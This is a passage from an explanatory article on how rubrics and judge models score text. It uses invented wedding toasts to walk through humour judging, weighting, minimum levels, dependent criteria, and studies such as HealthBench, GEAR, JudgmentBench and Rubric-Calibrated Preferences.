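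The average rating from many people is therefore a fair target even when individuals disagree a lot, as long as the raters resemble the audience and don't split into camps the way the readers of Toast F did. To check that there are enough raters, a developer can randomly divide them in half and see whether both groups rank the toasts in nearly the same order.

### Parts with an answer to check

People agree more when they judge whether an explanation of a joke is correct. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, had eight models explain 600 jokes, from simple puns to jokes about the news. They scored the explanations from 0 to 5 on accuracy and completeness, using a description of each level. In one pun, someone who has swallowed food colouring has "dyed a little inside". An explanation that points to "dyed" but never mentions "died" is accurate but incomplete.

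One of the researchers rated all 4,800 explanations, and two other people rated 320 of them again. Agreement (alpha) among the human raters was 0.57 for accuracy and 0.55 for completeness. Between the researcher and a judge model, Qwen2.5 72B, it was 0.57 and 0.52. The judge's ratings correlated less with the researcher's (0.64 and 0.60) than the other people's did (0.77 and 0.80), so the judge wasn't quite as good as a second human rater.

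Explanations of jokes are easier to judge than funniness because they can be plainly wrong. One joke credits a detergent company's profits to the teenage snack market, a reference to a 2018 craze for eating laundry pods. GPT-4o Mini explained it as a joke about teenagers being messy eaters. Anyone who remembers the craze can mark that explanation wrong, whether or not they find the joke funny.

A translated pun can also be checked in parts. In *Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026), French-speaking translators marked whether French versions of English puns kept the meaning and whether they contained wordplay. One English pun is that old photographers never die, they just lose their focus. A French version uses *objectif*, which can mean a lens or a goal.

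Four judge models either gave one verdict on the whole translation or judged meaning and wordplay separately. The table shows the percentage of their separate wordplay verdicts that matched people's. The second column is for an imaginary judge that always answers yes.

| Translations | Always yes | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By professionals | 100 | 96 | 87 | 97 | 88 |
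| By the best 2025 system | 79 | 78 | 77 | 78 | 77 |
| By 2023 systems | 37 | 50 | 54 | 41 | 43 |

The judges' high scores on professional translations are close to what a judge would get by always answering yes. On the 2023 translations, most of which were literal, a judge that always answered no would have been right 63% of the time, more often than any of the four judges.

The single verdict had the opposite fault, with only 3% to 43% of the professional translations passing. The separate verdicts on meaning were just as strict. At most 38% passed, perhaps because a translator often has to change what a sentence says to keep its pun. A translation had to pass on both meaning and wordplay to count as successful, so combining the separate verdicts would still have rejected most of the professional translations.

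Ermakova and colleagues report that a simple program separated literal translations from successful ones better than the judges did. The program checks whether a translation contains any of the words or phrases that carry the pun in human translations, such as *objectif*. It would miss a pun that none of the human translators had thought of, and could pass a sentence that uses *objectif* in only one sense.

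### Did splitting the criterion help?

Splitting humour into parts didn't make judges better at predicting what people find funny in any of these studies. In an early HumorRank experiment, a judge scored about 12,000 jokes from 1 to 5 on incongruity, resolution, language and punchline. 88.5% of the jokes got a weighted total of exactly 70 out of 100, and for 31% of the headlines, every joke got the same total. A single score from 1 to 20 wasn't much better, with 83% of scores between 13 and 16. Ajayi and Mitra then had the judge choose between two jokes, which avoids bunched scores but doesn't show whether either joke is any good.

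In the final version, the judge also names the mechanisms that made the winning joke work. In *HumorGen*, a judge using such labels found incongruity in 85% of winning jokes. But the judge labelled losing jokes only for their faults, so incongruity may have been just as common among them.

Separate verdicts are more useful for finding out what a judge gets wrong. The pun study shows that judges report wordplay almost everywhere and are too strict about meaning, and a single verdict would have hidden both faults. Loakman and colleagues' results suggest that judges can score a part of humour fairly well when that part has a right answer. But they didn't compare their two criteria with a single score, so the judges may have done well because of the task rather than because the criteria were separate.

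### Who tells the joke, and to whom

A joke can have a working comic mechanism and still be one that nobody should tell. The model in Ajayi and Mitra's HumorGen paper wrote a joke about Ethiopian police stations without officers that ended by mocking Ethiopians' hygiene, and the paper lists it as offensive.

Whether a joke suits an audience also depends on who is speaking, and models can be sensitive to this. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models to write jokes told by a member of one group about a member of another, then swapped the groups. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 67.5 percentage points more often when a wealthy person joked about a poor one than the other way round. For Grok 4, the gap was 3.8 points.

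They also showed the models fixed jokes and asked whether the speaker meant well. For the 400 jokes that mentioned no social group, the models still rated the speaker as more malicious when an able-bodied person told the joke to a disabled person than when the roles were reversed. With malicious counted as 1, uncertain as 0 and benign as −1, the gap ranged from 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.77 for Claude. Averaged over all pairs of groups, the gaps were only 0.07 to 0.20. In a third test, ratings of social harm rose by up to 1.5 points on a five-point scale when the speaker came from the more privileged group.

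Kim and colleagues treat these gaps as unfair, which is only partly convincing because people also interpret a joke differently depending on who tells it, and a quarter of the 400 jokes were aggressive in style. Swapping the groups changes a model's verdict, but it doesn't show which verdict is right.

When a judge applies a humour rubric, the speaker's identity can affect answers it shouldn't. If the judge is told that the person giving Kwame's toast is a foreign colleague rather than a Ghanaian one, it might reasonably score more strictly on whether a joke suits the guests. But a pun has the same two meanings whoever says it, so the verdict on its mechanism should stay the same. A developer can test this by having the judge score the same toasts with each description of the speaker.

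### A humour rubric for the toast

This rubric reports the four answers separately.

| Question | Answer | Who decides, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Does the toast attempt a joke? | yes or no | The judge model quotes every line meant as a joke. |
| Does each joke work? | yes or no for each joke | The judge says what the guests would expect and how the joke departs from it. It has the speaker's notes on references such as the lunch schedule. |
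| Is the toast funny? | 1 to 5 | About 20 people similar to the guests score it. Level 1 means "I didn't smile", 3 means "I smiled" and 5 means "I laughed several times". |
| Does each joke suit the guests? | yes or no for each joke | One reader from each family decides, and the speaker cuts or changes any joke that gets a no. |

If the scores for funniness have a standard deviation of 1.2 levels, the average of 20 scores has a standard error of about 0.27 levels. This is precise enough to distinguish a dull toast from a very funny one, but not to distinguish two good ones.

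Few people would recruit 20 raters to score one toast, but a developer who scores thousands could have 20 people rate a sample and check whether a judge's funniness scores follow the raters' averages. If they don't, it is better to leave the funniness score blank than to use the judge's guess.

The report on Toast A might list two attempted jokes, both of which work, and an average funniness score of 3.6. However, Esi's aunt says no to the lunch-schedule story because the older guests won't know what a colour-coded calendar is. The speaker could fix that with a short explanation, but Toast A is already too long, so something else has to be cut, and the stock closing joke is the obvious choice.

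## Combining many criterion scores into one result

The humour rubric gives four separate answers, which is enough for a speaker who wants to improve one toast. A developer who wants to pick the best of a hundred toasts, or to reward a model during training, needs a single number. The usual choice is the weighted average from the first section, which is the sum of each verdict's value times its criterion's weight, divided by the total weight. Here we apply it to two more invented toasts, with levels 1 to 5 scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

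| Criterion | Weight | Toast H | Toast J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the couple | 1 | yes | yes |
| Fits the time | 1 | yes | yes |
| Cultural awareness | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Humour | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Warmth | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

Toast H earns (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 3 + 1.5)/10, and Toast J earns (1 + 1 + 2.25 + 1.5 + 1.5)/10, so both score 0.725. Toast H is at level 2 for cultural awareness, which means it gets a custom or a name wrong. It still ties with Toast J because it scores two levels higher on humour, which has the same weight as cultural awareness.

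A program should calculate the combined score. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, cites studies in which models added up points incorrectly.

### Choosing the weights

Weights usually come from expert judgment. In ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, a criterion has a weight of 1 if it is nice to have and 3 if it is a core finding. Weights can also be estimated by regression from overall scores that people have already given. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the missing weights for a set of chemistry exam answers this way. On three of the four questions, the estimated weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the teaching assistants' scores. Regression may fit less well for speeches such as toasts, because the people who rate them are much less likely to follow a fixed formula.

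A criterion's influence on a ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. If every toast names the couple, the criterion that checks for this can't change the order, whatever its weight. If humour scores vary three times as much as cultural awareness scores, humour will have about three times the influence, even though both have a weight of 3.

### Negative points and HealthBench

With negative weights, the total is the points for every criterion met, including the penalties, divided by the positive points available. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $v_i$ is the value of its verdict, then

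$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Suppose the toast rubric also had the criterion "mocks the groom's family", worth −5 points. If Toast H did this, its score would fall from 0.725 to 0.225. In a longer rubric with 50 positive points instead of 10, the same penalty would lower the score by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Autorubric also raises any negative total to zero, so a bad response and a terrible one can get the same score.

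HealthBench uses this kind of scoring, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. Its 262 physicians worked across 60 countries, according to the OpenAI Forum. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, count an average of 11.48 criteria per conversation. If each of the 48,562 criteria belonged to only one of the 5,000 conversations, the average would be about 9.7, so some criteria must recur.

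Nagl reports that on the 34 consensus criteria, which at least two physicians validated, GPT-4.1 matched physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians matched each other's. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can judge those 34 criteria, but little evidence that it can judge the thousands written for single conversations. The comparison also doesn't test whether a given fault deserves −5 or −10.

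In OpenAI's 2025 results, seven of its models scored between 32.0 and 59.8 out of 100 on the full HealthBench benchmark, with o3 highest. A successor, HealthBench Professional, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in care, writing and research. Three or more physicians write and revise each rubric, according to Wizwand's summary page *HealthBench Professional*. The new benchmark subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so that longer answers don't score higher just by covering more criteria.

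As of May 2026, Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* listed scores of 62.7 for a system called MDIA, 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 47 for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have come out since, and these scores aren't comparable with those on the original benchmark.

### Minimum levels

A developer could require at least level 3 for cultural awareness, whatever the total. Toast H would then fail and Toast J would pass.

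Weights alone are a poor substitute for this rule. The other four criteria have a combined weight of 7, and each level of cultural awareness adds a quarter of that criterion's weight. To guarantee that a toast at level 2 never outscores one at level 3, cultural awareness would need a weight above 28, or more than 80% of the total weight. Humour would then hardly count, even when comparing acceptable toasts.

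The drawback of taking the minimum is that it magnifies the judge's mistakes. An error of one level on cultural awareness moves the weighted average by 0.075, but when the minimum is used, the same error determines whether the toast is accepted.

Suppose 80 of 100 toasts deserve level 3 or higher, and the judge is wrong about whether a toast meets that minimum for 15% of the good toasts and 15% of the bad ones. It rejects 29 toasts, 12 of them good, and passes 3 bad ones. Adding more minimums causes more good toasts to be rejected. If each of five minimums independently rejects 5% of good toasts, together they reject 23%.

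A minimum also doesn't help when the judge misses a fault. Nagl describes a Polish legal exam in which a judge model, given the examiners' criteria and the correct analysis, scored three model-written judgments 85 to 90 out of 100. The examiners had given the same judgments 8 to 37 points and failed them for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether a rule about such errors would have changed the judge's scores.

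For the toast, it would be safer to send any version the judge scores at level 2 or 3 to a Ghanaian reader. The judge could reject toasts by itself only if its verdicts on borderline toasts had matched readers' verdicts well, and its severity would need correcting first.

### Criteria that depend on one another

In practice, criteria often depend on each other, but a weighted sum treats them as separate, and the survey by Chen and colleagues includes mutual independence in its definition of a rubric. For example, a rubric for a toast might have one criterion, "gives the right meaning of Esi's name", and another, "builds the good wishes around that meaning". A toast with the wrong meaning could still get full credit for the wishes.

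Lv and colleagues call this false credit propagation. Their method, GEAR, has a model draw links between the criteria in each rubric before any response is scored. It then lowers the credit for a criterion when the one it depends on probably isn't met:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, and $\hat q_i$ is the adjusted score. The product runs over the criteria $j$ that $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that criterion $i$ keeps if $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ applies only when $j$ holds. The adjusted scores then go into the usual weighted sum.

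If the judge gives 0.9 for the wishes but 0.1 for the meaning, a strong link in GEAR reduces the credit for the wishes to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. A hard gate, which gives no credit unless the meaning scores at least 0.5, would reduce it to zero. The difference matters most when the judge is unsure. As the score for the meaning rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the credit jumps from 0 to 0.9 with the hard gate, but rises only from 0.50 to 0.58 with GEAR.

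Lv and colleagues trained two small models using each method to compute the reward. The table gives average scores on HealthBench, one writing benchmark and one legal benchmark.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the links. When people had confirmed that a prerequisite was met, the gate kept only 23% of the credit that depended on it, compared with 65% for GEAR, presumably because the judge often failed to recognize that it was met. A minimum level can also lose credit through this kind of judging error.

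Just over half of GEAR's gain came from rewriting the criteria, which needs no new formula. For the toast, the second criterion would become "gives the right meaning of Esi's name and builds the good wishes around it". This criterion breaks the rule of testing one thing at a time, but that's reasonable if giving the right meaning also has its own criterion.

### Counting the same fault twice

When criteria depend on each other, a response can also lose points more than once for the same mistake. German examination law forbids this, as Nagl explains. If a student's early error makes a later step wrong, the examiner must judge the later step by whether it follows from the student's earlier decision, although a new error in that step still counts.

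GEAR does nearly the opposite and withholds credit from anything that rests on a failed criterion. Each rule suits its purpose. An exam measures skill, and a student can reason well from a wrong starting point. Wedding guests hear only the result, so good wishes based on the wrong meaning of Esi's name don't help them.

Leaving out a criterion that doesn't apply can also make the total unfair. In an example from Nagl, question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but a defensible answer to A means that B never arises. Dividing by 10 penalises that answer, while dividing by 4 gives it full marks for less work. No formula can determine what the shorter route is worth, so someone has to decide.

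Redundant criteria double-count too, and giving correlated criteria less weight, as RRD does, only partly corrects for this.

### Uninformative criteria

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubric scores were related to sales. It used 60 conversations between human agents of a Chinese matchmaking company and parents seeking partners for their adult children. The parent bought the service in 25 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on each of seven criteria.

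| Score | Rank correlation with a sale |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 0.354 |
| Remembering earlier details | 0.018 |
| Total, original weights | 0.272 |
| Total, equal weights | 0.230 |
| Total, 40% for pacing and 0% for memory | 0.351 |

The total did worse than its two best parts. To see why, suppose $n$ criteria have equal weights and equal spread and are uncorrelated with one another. If only one is related to the outcome, with correlation $r$, the average of all $n$ has a correlation of $r/\sqrt{n}$ with the outcome. For example, if a criterion has a correlation of 0.368, averaging it with one irrelevant criterion lowers the correlation to 0.26.

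With 60 conversations, though, the gap between 0.368 and 0.272 could easily be due to chance, and the researchers didn't test whether it was. The best of seven criteria will also tend to look better than it is. The revised weights came from a pilot of 14 conversations, so the larger sample was a partly independent test of them, but the researchers recommend another test on new data.

A criterion unrelated to an outcome such as a sale should lose its weight only if the total score is meant to predict that outcome. Parents may value an agent who remembers what they said, whether or not they buy, so a criterion for remembering can still help measure the quality of the conversation.

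### JudgmentBench: adding up scores or comparing answers

Comparing answers directly avoids weights. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this method with rubric scoring on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email about a merger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three quality levels, following instructions that asked for excellent, good or intermediate analysis, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgment and nuance, with 50 versions of each answer at each level.

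Fifty-one lawyers took part. On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices. Yang and colleagues then combined all the lawyers' judgments on each task and checked whether the combined results matched the intended order of the three levels.

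| | Rubric scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments favouring the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The gap is much smaller in the second row than in the first. Combining many judgments magnifies a modest advantage. If 17 lawyers each choose correctly 66.9% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Combining rubric scores helps less because single scores were barely better than chance.

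In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single positive criterion, both answers got the same points. The excellent answer got more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of all comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. The rubrics mostly covered things that answers at every level did equally well or badly.

Penalties had little effect on the lawyers' rankings but a large effect on GPT-5.4's. Its average positive points rose from 9.4 at the intermediate level to 10.3 at the excellent level, but its average deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the excellent answers had slightly lower totals. The excellent answers were also about twice as long, which gave the judge more to find fault with.

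Length is the main reason to doubt the headline result. The better answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after Claude had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time at equal length, and length accounts for about 66% of its original advantage over chance.

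That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures cover different samples, and nobody adjusted the rubric figure for length, so they don't show that the methods are equally good. The longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis. Still, the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 probably exaggerates how much better lawyers recognise quality when they compare responses.

Nagl objects that the three levels differ on all six qualities at once, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are meant to detect that difference. Yang and colleagues partly address this by testing answers that mix strengths and weaknesses. GPT-5.4 favoured the better answer 58% of the time when it compared answers and 45% of the time when it scored them with a rubric. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat this test with lawyers.

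Nagl also points out that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers, so rubric quality may explain part of the result. He cites a study of 205 US law exam scripts in which comparing pairs with the professor's rubric did no better than scoring with it. A ranking also doesn't give a student reasons, or a grade that stays the same when the other scripts change. Xie and colleagues note that a preference can be derived from scores on each criterion but doesn't show which criteria a response met.

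Developers can combine the two methods by comparing responses on one criterion at a time. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested this on people's preferences between pieces of code. Scoring each response separately matched those preferences 47.5% of the time with equal weights and 49.6% with weights chosen by a model. Comparing the pair on each criterion matched them 61.8% of the time. The pairwise approach also generated its criteria differently, so the comparison may not account for the whole gain.

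### Why scores bunch together among the best responses

A rubric does little to separate good responses, because they meet most of its criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted yes/no criteria. One model meets each criterion 95% of the time and a better model 98% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, the first model gets full marks on 60% of responses and the second on 82%, so the two tie with full marks about half the time.

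On HealthBench's consensus criteria, six of the seven models in OpenAI's results scored between 88.7 and 92.8. On a harder subset of HealthBench conversations, all seven scored between 0 and 31.6.

Harder criteria separate the best responses but leave weak ones tied at the bottom, so a rubric needs criteria with a range of difficulties. Even then, two excellent toasts may differ only in something no criterion mentions, such as the rhythm of the closing line. JudgmentBench had a related problem, where the lawyers' total scores were spread widely but the spread did not match the quality levels.

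### Rubric-Calibrated Preferences

Comparison can separate close responses, but it only ranks them against one another, so it can't show whether the best of ten toasts is any good. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) suggests using comparisons and ratings for different purposes. In the study, the same experts both compared and rated images. Their comparisons gave more consistent rankings, while the ratings they agreed on fixed the scale.

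Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, do something similar with a judge model and search results. The method has three steps:

1. **Compare.** The judge reads ten documents at a time for one search query and gives each a relevance score. Only the differences between these scores count. From many such groups, a program estimates a strength $\theta_i$ for each document, so that document $i$ beats document $k$ with probability $\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_k)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.
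2. **Check.** The judge also answers five yes/no questions about each document. They range from whether its topic is related to the query, which is easy to meet, to whether it treats the topic in depth.
3. **Calibrate.** The program finds the stretch $\tau_j$ and shift $\alpha_j$ for each query $j$ that best predict the yes/no answers:

$$P(\text{yes on criterion } c)=\sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_j\theta_i+\alpha_j-\beta_c)\big)$$

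Each criterion's difficulty $\beta_c$ and sharpness $\gamma_c$ are the same for every query, so a document whose calibrated strength, $\tau_j\theta_i+\alpha_j$, equals a criterion's difficulty always has a 50% chance of meeting it. The criterion "directly answers the question" has a difficulty of 0.71 and a sharpness of 1.16, so a document with a calibrated strength of 1.71 has a 76% chance of meeting it. Calibration never changes the order of documents within a query, because $\tau_j$ is positive.

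Schmidt and colleagues tested the method against 7,080 grades from 46 people. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. When one document was useful and the other unhelpful, the calibrated scores ranked the useful one higher 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmarks' original labels, counting each tie as half a correct ranking.

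They also compared rerankers, which are programs that reorder search results. In 185 contests, the reranker people preferred won under either the new scores or the original labels, but not both. That reranker won under the new scores in 72.4% of these contests, compared with about 53% expected by chance.

The yes/no criteria alone distinguished about as many pairs of rerankers as the full method did. The comparisons mainly broke ties between documents. Three other models preferred the full method's order to the criteria-only order 81% to 99% of the time when they had a preference, but no people judged the two orders.

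The human graders' questions were designed to resemble the five criteria, which probably raised the agreement. Cohere funded the work and sells two of the 14 rerankers tested. The method also places everything on one scale. This suits relevance fairly well, but for toasts it would again let humour make up for a cultural mistake. A developer could run the method separately for humour and cultural awareness, with five criteria of rising difficulty for each.

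### When to report a profile without a total

Sometimes no weights are needed. If one toast is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on one, it wins under any positive weights. Toasts H and J aren't like that. The difference between their totals is

$$\text{score}_H-\text{score}_J=\frac{0.5\,(w_{\text{humour}}-w_{\text{culture}})}{\sum_i w_i},$$

so the winner depends entirely on which of the two criteria has more weight. If the speaker can't say which matters more, a total would only hide that choice.

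A profile, which lists the verdict on each criterion, is better than a single total when the judge is unreliable on a heavily weighted criterion, when users want different things, or when someone will revise the response. Training and automatic selection still need a rule for choosing between responses, but the developer can keep the profile alongside the total and check whether reasonable changes to the weights reverse the ranking.

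The profile for Toast H would show a 5 for humour and a 2 for cultural awareness, with a note that the toast gives the wrong meaning for Esi's name. The speaker can fix that in one sentence. The meaning then becomes an accurate detail chosen for these guests, so cultural awareness rises to 4 and the total to 0.875.
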